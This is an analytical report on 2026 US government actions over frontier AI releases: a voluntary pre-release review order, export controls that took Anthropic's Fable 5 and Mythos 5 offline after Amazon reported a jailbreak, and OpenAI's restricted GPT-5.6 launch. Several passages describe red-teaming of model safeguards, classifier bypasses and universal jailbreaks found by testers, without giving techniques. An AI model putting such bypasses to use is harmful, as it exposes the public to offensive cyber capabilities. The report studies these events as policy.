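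The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The signed order cut the window from 90 days to 30, and it required the agencies to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, whereas the draft had named only the director. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, called the signed order a "minor win" for the industry. He thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, because Trump had signed practically the same document.

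Sacks disagreed, calling the shorter window a "game changer" that would let developers take part without delaying releases. That is plausible if a developer can hand over a nearly finished model while completing its own tests, but less so if the model keeps changing until the last weeks. The government would then have tested a different version from the one the public gets.

He also wrote that participants in the talks had agreed to cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and to leave out incremental versions. Neither text contains that limit. A developer would have to trust the NSA's director to apply an understanding reached in private talks, and would find it hard to check whether that had happened because the threshold is classified.

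The delay also left older questions unanswered. An industry source had asked Axios why the Treasury, which has little record in testing software, should lead on finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The Treasury kept that role. The source also asked whether a developer could share a model with allied governments for their own safety tests while American officials were examining it. The final order does not address this, though a shorter window makes any such restriction less burdensome.

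### Reactions to the signed order

The large companies praised the order. Sam Altman said it got "the balance right", Google's Kent Walker called it "an important step forward", and Microsoft and Meta also welcomed it, according to Business Today's *Trump's new AI order could change how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic launch* (2026). TechNet, which represents technology executives, and Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of large companies, issued supportive statements. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) singled out the voluntary framework and the safeguards for confidential information.

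Smaller firms were more wary. In *Reinforces Need for Congressional Action on Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the Association for Competitive Technology, which represents start-ups and small technology businesses, welcomed the absence of compulsory review. But it warned that the scheme could become "a de facto gatekeeping process" if customers, federal buyers or infrastructure operators came to expect participation, and it asked the government not to add to "the policy fog for startups". Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, quoted in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), thought such gatekeeping could favour established companies.

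Law firms told developers to prepare as if they would take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advised them to consider adding up to 30 days to release schedules, testing their models' cyber abilities themselves and arranging security clearances for staff. The order has no penalty for staying out, but the lawyers warned that a company that did so might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, added that a developer that refused testing could face criticism if its model later harmed national security. They also told developers to insist on legal and technical protection for their information before sharing it. Ropes & Gray noted that foreign governments might object if developers from their countries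 gave a model to an American intelligence agency.

This advice shows how a voluntary scheme can affect launch plans before it exists. Developers did not yet know the threshold, the terms of access or how officials would pick partners, but their lawyers could already list reasons to plan for the full window.

Many policy analysts worried about the choice of partners. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but told Vigliarolo (2026), in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, that its vague criteria could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who went further and called the scheme's "voluntarism" a fiction.

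Senator Bernie Sanders thought the order too weak, saying it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Ruth Whittaker of the centre-left think tank Third Way (2026) objected to making AI policy by executive order, because presidents had built up and torn down the rules several times since 2023, giving developers "whiplash". By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances* (2026) praises the order as one of the strongest federal actions so far, although Trump had adopted few of the group's proposals. The group may have judged that a weak system would be easier to build on than no system, which was what Sacks feared.

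### Would blocking a mild order have led to a harsher one?

Frazier and Rozenshtein, two legal scholars writing in Lawfare on 26 May, argued that opponents of the draft had acted against their own interests. They considered the draft about as modest as a serious federal response could be. Without it, they argued, officials would still seek access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. When a serious AI-enabled attack came, a White House under intense pressure would improvise without a tested procedure and probably overreach.

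They accepted that the order had drawbacks. A 90-day window could put a participating developer behind a competitor that stayed out. The government might lack the staff to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Officials could favour some companies when choosing trusted partners, and a voluntary programme could become a template for a compulsory one. Frazier had helped propose a similar period of early government access, so he was partly defending his own idea.

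The opposing argument is that blocking a voluntary scheme is the best chance of preventing a compulsory one. Ropes & Gray described how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory without a new law. Once most large developers take part, participation becomes the standard of care, which is what others expect of a responsible company. There is also a precedent from 2023, when Biden's White House obtained voluntary testing commitments from developers and his October order then made reporting compulsory, though that duty did not outlast his presidency.

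Stopping the order did not remove the power that officials were already using. Frazier and Rozenshtein's account of what happens without an order fits the case of Mythos, where the White House opposed wider access before any voluntary scheme was in place. Kahn called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model, and noted that officials had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable.

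Their prediction about a later overreaction is harder to test, because Trump signed nearly the same order a week after they published it. What happened next counts against any simple version of their argument, because officials improvised even with a mild order in force. By 9 July the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and that summer OpenAI restricted a launch at the government's request. But the framework was not due until August, so these cases do not show that a working procedure would have failed.

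Both arguments depend on the order being more binding than it was. Its threshold was secret, it set no enforceable time limit, and it did not restrict other legal powers, so it gave developers little protection from improvised demands. But it gave officials a test and a process that they could later make compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein's case is a stronger argument for published rules that limit the reviewers than for this order, and they expected stability to come from Congress.

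## The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order that disclaimed licensing. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

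### Amazon's warning

Anthropic had released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards were meant to keep users away from the model's most dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that much of this protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like harmful cyber work. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually reach only low-risk material.

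Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

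Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the finding reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

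Herrera and Nolan report that on Friday 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The company replied that other available models could do the same things. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### How access to a hosted model became an export

An export control is a legal restriction on giving foreign persons or countries access to a technology. It usually applies to goods a company ships abroad or files it sends there. Users of a hosted model send prompts over the internet and get answers back, but the model itself stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company.

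Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad.

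The letter's licence requirement applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement therefore covered a customer in Berlin, a German student in Boston and a German engineer on a work visa at Anthropic.

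Lutnick cited two provisions as legal authority for the controls. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

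The most doubtful step was treating use of the model as a "release" of its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Mayer Brown adds that the industry had taken BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to mean that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

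Commerce could respond in two ways. It could point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, since Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of copying its models that way. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That argument supports a control on certain answers more easily than a control on the whole model. A complete ban on foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters could block the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

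Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. Commerce lifted the controls seven days later.

The order would have let Americans keep using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so each foreign user who got through could have exposed the company to prosecution. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

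### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks ended that Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that no current model can meet that standard.

The first reversal came in a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. The list held more than 100 companies, according to Politico's reporting, relayed in The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that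 "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in a statement carried by MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter and reports that the standoff lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and after that they had to buy usage credits.

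Before the model returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which made the model slightly less useful.

Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to new models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign staff to work beside government evaluators, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government tests. Lutnick had written on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. Neither side has said whether Commerce would have lifted the controls without these commitments.

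After 30 June, the law no longer required a licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, could have Mythos 5. In that respect, the arrangement had become de facto licensing.

### The reasons that Commerce did not publish

Commerce did not publish its directive, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and printed the wording on 16 June. Lutnick had named his legal grounds but had not described the danger in any detail. Anthropic had written on 12 June that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak.

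Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest official explanation in July, before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks of letting the model spread, and that it "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's involvement. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of others in the department and named CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and had not needed to.

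CAISI's assessment is not public either. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's view of the safeguards gave Commerce little reason to act, although the centre could still have warned about what the model could do without them.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick for the missing information. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains their letter of 18 June, with twelve questions. They asked what technical evaluations supported the order, who had prepared them, and whether the Commerce Department had tested other companies' models by the same standard. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore access and who would decide. The provision on emerging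 technologies calls for public notice and consultation between agencies before Commerce identifies a technology for control, and the members asked whether the department had skipped these steps.

They requested a reply by 26 June. That day, Lutnick told Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026). He did not say publicly what had changed.

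Some of the government's decisions are hard to explain from the public statements. The reported jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and only a small group of users. Access to Mythos 5 was then restored before access to Fable. Officials may have been more willing to restore access for a fixed list of known organisations than for the general public, but the government gave no reason for holding Fable back longer.

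### What customers and developers lost

Customers had Fable 5 for less than four days before losing access for about 18 days. Anthropic described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though that figure must include many who never tried it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, the launch offer included Fable at no extra cost in most paid plans until 22 June. Subscribers therefore lost ten of the offer's fourteen days and got a week at half their allowance in exchange. Developers who paid by volume had to return to Opus 4.8, at half the price, or move to another company's model. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer to regain access than Anthropic's direct customers.

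Organisations on the government's list were without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Glasswing partners left off the list waited longer. Axios reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The R Street Institute quoted a researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings and who called the government's response an "own goal" because defenders would normally use the prompts. The damage to defence may have been smaller than these reactions suggest. Anthropic wrote that its other models were unaffected, so partners presumably kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview.

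Estimates of the financial damage were mostly forecasts. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 19 June the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would do so before 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent to about 78 per cent. FutureSearch expected a delay, rather than a loss of customers, because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice, and regulators would examine that disclosure closely.

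Sales in the following months suggest that most customers came back. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this growth slow by the company's standards. He blames stronger rivals, disappointing Opus models, Fable's data-retention rules and possibly a seasonal dip, but does not mention the suspension. The retention rules are connected with the same worry, though, because Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect jailbreaks. The quarter began on the day Fable returned, so its revenue is weak evidence of what the company lost in June.

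Foreign customers had learned that Washington could cut them off within hours. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". According to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, there was much talk at the G7 summit that week of "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies, but foreign leaders knew they could not rely on their own countries' models alone.

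### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Many observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use. The dispute began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared its models a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove them within 180 days. These dates come from the appeal court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

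The courts have disagreed about whether the government's actions against Anthropic were lawful. In August, a federal district court in California largely sided with the company, finding the actions retaliatory and a violation of its right to free speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). On 25 September, an appeal court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a parallel case under a procurement law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

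Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere, whatever the courts decide.

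### Security or retaliation

Hegseth encouraged the suspicion when he wrote, two days after the export order, that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that each day proved it right. The department also announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities.

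But Hegseth did not issue the order, and his satisfaction with it does not show that he influenced it. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Commerce also lifted its controls within three weeks, while the Defense Department kept its own ban. If both restrictions had been part of a single campaign against the company, the dispute with Commerce would probably have been harder to settle.

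David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, writing that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Semafor also reported that the company had "brushed off" the White House's concerns. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign of concern before the ultimatum. Both accounts could be true if the request and refusal happened in the final few hours.

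Security officials were also uneasy about who already had access to Mythos. The Washington Post, as relayed by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the government approved a list of 111 further organisations for access and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such links. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. If so, Amazon's report may have determined the timing of an action that some officials already wanted, which would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5.

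Anthropic's technical case against the order is fairly strong. The company reran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models, and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. On 12 June it had described the findings as minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it acknowledged that in one case Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, but it found that every model it tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, though outsiders with access to the report could repeat the tests. If the results are right, attackers could have used other models to get everything in the report while Fable was blocked.

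Officials could still have had reason to worry. Even a bypass that yields little shows that the filters have gaps, and Anthropic itself had assessed the model behind them as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. Nobody could be sure how much the next bypass would expose. These concerns might justify an urgent investigation and perhaps a short pause, but they apply to every capable model with imperfect safeguards, so they do not explain why officials acted against only one developer.

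Saif Khan, who had advised the Commerce Department on emerging technology under Biden, told Politico he thought the administration had dismissed the risks for so long that it had hired no experts and done no preparation. He called its decisions "opaque, almost vibes-based" and said they amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", which would soon hurt companies' income. At the time, both of Anthropic's newest models were under export controls, and OpenAI had just limited a launch at the government's request. Commerce cleared Anthropic's models four days later.

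Dean Ball, who had written Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, was more sympathetic to the administration. He called its concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought officials were "likely overreacting". The evidence fits Ball's judgement better than the theory that the controls were purely retaliation, although the dispute with the Defense Department probably made officials less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

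### What other developers learned

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that "you need the government's permission to release a frontier AI model." This overstated the law, because Commerce had written to only one company about two models. But the June order's disclaimer about licensing did not protect Anthropic, because Lutnick relied on export law instead.

In July, Kessler explicitly linked export controls to the voluntary scheme. A member of the House committee asked him how the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme. He answered that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the order. That pathway did not yet exist, and the agencies had until 1 August to build it.

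The American and British governments had both examined Fable before its release, as the think tank CEPA emphasised. CEPA wrote that the government had "cleared" the model, but this overstates what the test could do, because it was voluntary and CAISI had no power to approve anything. Either way, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable three days after launch because of a finding by another company.

The precedent might also affect companies other than frontier developers. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading, any company offering AI through the cloud could need licences for its foreign users and staff, and that makers of security tools were especially exposed. On a narrower reading, BIS was concerned only about the models' offensive cyber abilities. The firm suggested that BIS could resolve the question by publishing a control with technical thresholds, so that developers would know what level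 of ability concerned the government. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Anthropic did not object to strict rules as such. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the order, Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" and wanted the government to be able to block models that failed. In its 12 June statement, the company repeated that the government should have this power, under a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

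After the controls ended, Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale considers how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first measure. The scale would give officials and developers a common way to describe the next jailbreak, but it would not bind Commerce, which could still send another letter.

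## OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June 2026. At the government's request, it gave them to only about 20 approved organisations that day and released them to the public on 9 July. Officials used no formal legal power to restrict the launch, whereas they had imposed export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier. Critics still saw the launch as evidence that voluntary review had become licensing in practice.

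### The government's request

GPT-5.6 comes in three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and had given the White House a preview of GPT-5.6's capabilities. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked OpenAI to release the models first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

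Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The Information reported that Altman told employees about the limited preview the same day and called it the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. In a memo on Thursday he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

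Axios' source said officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. That was a fair description of Sol on some tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Sol a score of 73.5 per cent, against 74.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 47.9 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security company that tested Sol before release, found it only equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5.

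The explanation does not fit Luna, which scored below GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, on three of the four cyber tests in OpenAI's comparison. The public still had to wait for Luna too. Neither side has explained whether officials asked for that or OpenAI chose to release the whole model family together.

### What OpenAI acknowledged and what it left out

OpenAI said in its 26 June announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had shown officials its plans in advance and was limiting the launch "at their request". It objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", saying that it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI said it was going along for now because this was the "strongest path to broader availability" in the coming weeks.

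The company was more guarded about who chose the partners. It described them as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean it had just sent officials a list. Altman's memo had said the government was approving each customer. Executives told reporters that OpenAI sent names and got feedback, but they could not give details of how the White House approved customers, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The announcement also left out which officials had made the request, what OpenAI expected to happen if it refused, and what it had to do before a general release.

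Altman was blunter on X. He called the restriction "Bad news" and wrote that the preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He added that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could, which implied that OpenAI alone did not control the date.

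By 9 July Altman sounded more content. He told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Bessent, but did not describe any of them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly. He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*).

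In its launch post that day, OpenAI credited the preview with strengthening the models' safeguards and did not mention the US government. In June OpenAI had also described the government's request in the models' system card, a report on their abilities and safety tests, but it left that passage out of the July version. A customer who read only the July documents could have thought the preview was an ordinary trial.

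### Thirteen days of restricted access

OpenAI released the models publicly 13 days after the preview began. Officials had seen them before then, but neither side has disclosed when the government's review started. Under the June order, such a preview would count as the trusted-partner stage, which has no set length.

About 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name, had access at first, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. They could use the models through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, or connect their own software to the models, which were not yet in ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to add partners, including some abroad, the following week, and by 8 July it was expanding the preview globally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Some earlier testers apparently lost access in the meantime. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot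 platform T3 Chat, wrote that he "quickly started to go insane without it".

The government was still working out its review procedure while OpenAI went through it. On 2 July, six days into the preview, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who should get access at home and abroad.

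On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which a source had confirmed the day before. CAISI had run more tests, although the June order gave it no role. OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed the report, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". But Smillie reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders.

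It is also unclear who gave the clearance, if there was one. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) attributed it to the White House, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* attributed it to the Commerce Department. Both relied on Axios, which had named only the Trump administration.

### No published test

The government has not publicly named a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass. The classified threshold in the June order was not due until August, and OpenAI executives told reporters on 26 June that no voluntary framework existed yet.

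CAISI does not appear to have published its results on GPT-5.6 either. It does publish evaluations of Chinese models. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 went on general release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included a CAISI evaluation of biological capabilities. The GPT-5.6 card covers outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups, but none by CAISI.

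OpenAI applied its own test, set out in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is rated "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Sol found flaws and pieces of exploits in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but never produced a complete exploit, so OpenAI rated it "High", one level below Critical. Officials have not said publicly whether they used the same threshold.

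American officials reportedly demanded in June that Anthropic have safeguards nobody could bypass, but they probably did not require this of OpenAI. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. If American officials knew of these results, they let OpenAI launch on easier terms than they had first offered Anthropic.

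### The argument that review had become licensing

Later that summer, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest case that the administration had created a licensing system. He accepted that no single step had created one, but argued that the steps together had. In his view, the government was now deciding what standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it.

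He first pointed out that Congress had not explicitly authorised the president to control releases and that Trump's own order disclaimed licensing. Both points are accurate, but they show only that any licensing was informal. The lack of a statute matters more for the risk of abuse. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warned that, with no published criteria or appeal process, officials could discriminate between companies and leave the disfavoured ones with no legal recourse.

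Conner then called the recent controls on Anthropic "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models" and was certain that OpenAI had taken note. It very likely had, since Anthropic's public model was still offline on 26 June. But Conner offered no evidence from inside OpenAI, and Axios' source said the company had been working with officials since before the controls. Fear of the same treatment may have led OpenAI to accept terms it disliked, but it can't have prompted talks that began earlier.

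OpenAI's compliance is the strongest part of the case, because the company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 and publicly objected to restricting it.

OpenAI announced the date of the general release late on 7 July, the same day a source told Axios that the government had approved it. Conner wrote that this was "formalizing the practice of government approval". That goes too far, because the White House denied giving any approval and neither side has published a record of one. The timing is also consistent with OpenAI having always expected to wait about two weeks, and Altman's forecast on 25 June was almost exactly right.

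Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, had already described an "informal" licensing regime that began with Mythos and had "no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into what was effectively "a backdoor licensing regime". Iwry's description fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because officials did not invoke existing legal powers over GPT-5.6.

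Conner wanted Congress to give the government a temporary power to hold back a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He warned that without such limits, officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats.

### The replies

The White House answered that OpenAI had no legal duty to wait or to ask. This is correct, and OpenAI also described its situation as voluntary. But Conner's claim is about what companies do in practice, so the White House did not address it.

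More relevantly, OpenAI had its own reasons to release the models in stages. In its June announcement, it said it chose a "phased release" because it was uncertain how people might misuse them. It also wanted to learn whether the new safeguards would get in the way of legitimate work. Four private testing groups had started attacking those safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month, so they had not finished when the preview began. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before the general release, so the extra time was evidently useful. Yet Altman had said the company was planning an open launch, so these reasons had not been enough to make it wait.

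The delay was also short. This doesn't refute Conner either, since permission can be required even when it is granted quickly, but it does weaken the inference that OpenAI complied out of fear. OpenAI would be dealing with these officials for years and was helping them design the review framework, so it might have agreed to a two-week delay simply to stay on good terms. That motive would be a less plausible explanation for a six-month delay.

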